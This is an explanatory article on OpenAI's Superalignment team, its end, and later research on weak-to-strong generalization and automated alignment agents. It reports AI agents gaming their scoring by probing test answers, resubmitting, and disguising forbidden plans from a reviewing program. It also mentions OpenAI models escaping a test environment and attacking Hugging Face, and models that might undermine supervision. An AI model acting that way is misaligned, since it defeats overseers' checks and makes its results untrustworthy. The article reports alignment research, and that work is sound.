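| Interpretability and robustness | Underinvested | Part of validation |
| Deadline | None | Four years |
| Computing power | No commitment | 20% of what OpenAI had secured to date |

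The two statements about existing methods are compatible, since the earlier one was about AI that could help with research and the later one was about AI much smarter than people. But OpenAI was now asking for scientific breakthroughs, and it acknowledged in a footnote that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training.

OpenAI wrote in another footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved. This was a demanding standard because alignment researchers agreed on so little. OpenAI set no numerical test, and added that if it fell short of very high confidence, it hoped its findings would help everyone plan accordingly. In a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike put the deadline in mid-2027 and described handing research tasks to AI one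 after another.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called OpenAI's pledge of resources a real and meaningful commitment, but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. In December the team published its experiments on weak models supervising stronger ones.

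Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, within days of each other. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike, however, said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities and had reached a breaking point, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups.

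In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) drew on six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All six said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five sources said the problem got worse after Altman's return, when the team no longer had Sutskever to argue for it, while one said the problem had existed from the start.

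Part of the dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the team could arguably count. On the loosest reading, OpenAI still had three years left to deliver when it closed the team, but it had turned down the team's requests, which is hard to reconcile with that reading.

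A later figure also suggests that the team received less than OpenAI had pledged. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team's share of computing power had been about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of OpenAI's growing total, it isn't directly comparable with the pledge, because 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 2% of a total ten times as large. Kahn's sources, however, compared what the team received with the July 2023 amount.

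OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future AI toward tests of models then in development. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later stated this preference more generally, describing safety as a science that the company learns through iterative deployment and not from theory alone.

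By August 2024, the three people who wrote the 2022 plan and Steven Bills, the neuron paper's first author, had all left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

### Reorganization and a proposal for limits

OpenAI kept rearranging its safety work. Gizmodo reported that in February 2026 it dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. The same month, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the reorganization was the second such merger in under two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote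 in a staff memo obtained by WIRED that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which placed greater demands on safety.

The merger could help safety researchers avoid what happened to Superalignment, which lost its influence over compute when it lost Sutskever. A safety team whose boss also runs research may more easily get chips and early access to models. But the same executive now has to weigh safety concerns against the pace of research, and a separate head of safety would have had less reason to compromise.

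In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

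That autumn OpenAI's leaders turned to the question of when to hold AI back, which the 2022 plan had left out. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported Pachocki's proposal for shared limits in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Altman and Brockman took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

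As a measure they suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

`perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )`

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and if it improves to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity can be used to compare models on the same text, but it doesn't by itself show how far a model exceeds people or whether people can control it. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

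The proposal partly answers the commenter who asked in 2022 how OpenAI would hold off on its next model. OpenAI argues that developers must share the same rules, or cautious ones will fall behind, and it says that its own pause in training that September came at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, took the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is too harsh on the demand for safeguards, which could stop a developer if someone enforced it, but nobody currently does.

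## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model, and can AI do the research?

The Superalignment team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), is about how a model behaves on tasks where people can't tell good answers from bad ones, even with help. Nobody could study that directly, because AI much smarter than people didn't exist, so the researchers used a small model to stand in for people and a large one to stand in for superhuman AI.

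A large model trained on a small model's labels might learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes, since the training rewards it for doing so. OpenAI hoped that the large model already knew most of what it needed, as GPT-3 had before InstructGPT. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also tell to some extent whether the code does what the user asked. The small model would then only have to show the large one which task to do. When a large model trained this way does better than the small model that supervised it, OpenAI calls the result weak-to-strong generalization.

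### Three training runs and a score

Each experiment had three runs:

1. **Weak supervisor.** Train a small model on correct labels for half of the data, then have it label the other half.
2. **Strong student.** Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. **Strong ceiling.** Train the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do.

Burns and colleagues summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

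`PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)`

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a gain of one point also gives 0.5 if the supervisor and the ceiling are two points apart.

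All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In the results, "GPT-2-level" refers to a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (yes-or-no questions on ethics, common sense, science and so on) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
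| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling (predict which answer people prefer) | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers |

### Letting the student disagree

The best results on language tasks came from changing the loss so that the student could hold on to its own opinion:

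`loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, s)`

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", w is the supervisor's, and s is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE, or cross-entropy, measures how badly f fits a target. The formula amounts to training the student toward a weighted average of w and s, (1 − α)w + αs.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training would pull the student down toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the supervisor what the task is.

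With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues described GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor as performing close to GPT-3.5 on these tasks, while OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), placed its performance somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Students trained with the new loss also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

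But the same arithmetic also preserves the student's own mistakes. The method also sets the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which requires knowing roughly how often "yes" is correct. According to an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, this balancing is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

### Chess and human preferences

In chess, PGR fell as the student grew larger relative to its supervisor. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students worse at finding the best move than they were without fine-tuning. Results improved when a small model trained a slightly larger one, which then labeled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This method, called bootstrapping, is a small-scale version of OpenAI's plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. It helped only slightly on language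 tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

The poor result on reward modeling is the most worrying of the three, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student on the text of the conversations, without telling it which answers people preferred. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped training at the best moment, but they needed correct labels to find that moment, so this isn't a usable method. They concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They didn't train a model against any of these reward models, so they didn't find out how much damage the remaining errors would do.

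### Where the analogy breaks down

The main weakness Burns and colleagues acknowledged is that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors than the students in the experiments did. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman one will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If it were trained on human labels, it could learn to predict the labeler's answers, including the errors. The students in the experiments had no such practice at predicting the small models that supervised them. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although the training pushed all of them to agree. The 2023 results may therefore be too optimistic.

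Pretraining may also have made the tasks too easy. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included science questions like those in the tests, along with answers from people who knew the subject. No such text exists for knowledge that no human has. To check whether this mattered, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. This is decent evidence that the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers, at least for images.

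Another limitation is that the experiments gave the student no incentive to hide its knowledge. They test whether weak labels can draw out knowledge from a cooperative model, which is a different problem from supervising a deceptive one.

### Will weak labels lead to the right answer?

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for how a student can beat its teacher: the student can represent more than the teacher, stronger constraints keep it from fitting every label, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The last fits what Burns and colleagues saw. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse, well before it had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise attributes the method's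 limits to the quality of the weak model and to overtraining on its labels.

Burns and colleagues expected plain training on unlimited weak labels to make the strong model imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) raised a related objection in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assumed that a pretrained model contains several hidden "concepts", or ways of answering, and that aligning it changes only how often it uses each one. Under these assumptions, the pretrained model answers correctly within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions, while the weak labels reflect the right proportions but contain the supervisor's errors. Training on a mixture of the model's answers and the weak labels leaves some of both errors, and more data doesn't remove them.

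Somerstep and colleagues proved a similar limit for label refinement, in which the strong model uses weak labels to write better ones. The weak labels don't identify the right concept with certainty, so the strong model keeps giving some weight to the wrong ones. They found a procedure that converges on the right answer under their assumptions, but considered it too idealized for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

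This doesn't contradict the 2023 results, because a student can recover 80% of the gap and still never recover the rest. Somerstep and colleagues cite other theorists who have proved that training with a weak supervisor works under different assumptions. The objection matters more for safety than for performance, since the remaining errors could be on the questions where people are least able to notice them.

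The confidence loss gives uneven results in tests on other models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise the open model Qwen-14B. They also tested their own method, in which the student learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly and uses its own answer when it probably can.

| PGR | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
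|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective method | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student less accurate than GPT-2. GPT-2 was right about 65% of the time on both SciQ and BoolQ, so no one could have predicted from its accuracy that the loss would help on SciQ and hurt on BoolQ. Lang and colleagues could measure the difference because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. Their own method did better on all three tasks, but it needs correct labels from other tasks to teach the student to recognize when it knows something. *Trust Functions* (2026) also addresses which weak labels a student should trust, and notes a persistent gap between earlier methods and training on correct labels.

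### Claude agents take on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had given this research problem to AI agents. The team included Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the 2023 paper at OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training partly because a program can grade it. An agent tries a training method, and the PGR measures how well it worked.

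The supervisor was an open Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000.

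One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example, based on the supervisor's confidence, whether the strong model agreed, and whether the strong model's prediction stayed consistent when the prompt changed. It combines the two models' predictions into a new label, trains the student on the new labels, and repeats the process with the improved student's predictions.

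Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew, because they had only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls this the agents' most effective method, but a different method scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues tried only one method in production, so the result is little evidence of how the best one would perform there.

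The best method carried over to other tasks on the small models, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

The agents also exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could change its prediction for just one test example and learn the correct answer from whether the score went up. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

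Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents had repeatedly consulted the test data during their search, so 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The results on mathematics and code are a better guide because the researchers allowed some tuning on those tasks but no changes to the methods.

### Ten alignment failures

That August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of reducing ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. They were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model, and any method that clearly reduced general ability on three standard tests was rejected.

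A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the model's starting result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30% instead of 50%.

| Failure | Gap closed | Failure | Gap closed |
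|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Privacy violation | 57% |
| Deception | 82% | Power seeking | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Hallucination | 40% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Social bias | 60% | Sycophancy | 26% |

The gains also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up under Petri, a tool that tries to provoke bad behavior from a model in simulated conversations. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

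The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, but it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents needed about 3 to 15 hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea, except on reward hacking, so their advantage may have come more from iteration than from better ideas. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

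In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best data set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic called it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

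That comparison favors Sonnet 5, because its data only had to improve the ten behaviors in the test, while production training has to cover far more. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a much smaller gap than the one between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4. Still, a slightly weaker model did help align a stronger one, which is what OpenAI's plan required at each step.

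A Claude monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic believed the monitor had caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's intentions still tended to show in its written reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models. The blog version later took a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

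### Research that a program can't score

OpenAI had bet that people could evaluate alignment research more easily than they could produce it. The April study offers some direct support, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expected the methods to become harder to understand and check if developers rewarded agents only for results, because the agents might then find methods that work but that nobody understands.

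In both studies, though, a program did most of the evaluating. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments and making particular systems more aligned from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The Anthropic agents did the experiments and the training, but people decided what counted as deception or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues warned that agents have nothing to work toward when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

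In his blog post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike accepts that tasks without a reliable score, such as choosing what to research, could become the bottleneck. He suggests training models on examples of good research judgement, or letting them try many things and replicate the most interesting results. Replication would expose lucky results like those the agents got by resubmitting, but not a flawed measure, because a method that exploits one will do so every time.

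OpenAI's progress has also been greatest on well-defined work. In September 2026 it said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out such tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work. These figures cover AI research in general and don't count alignment separately. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.
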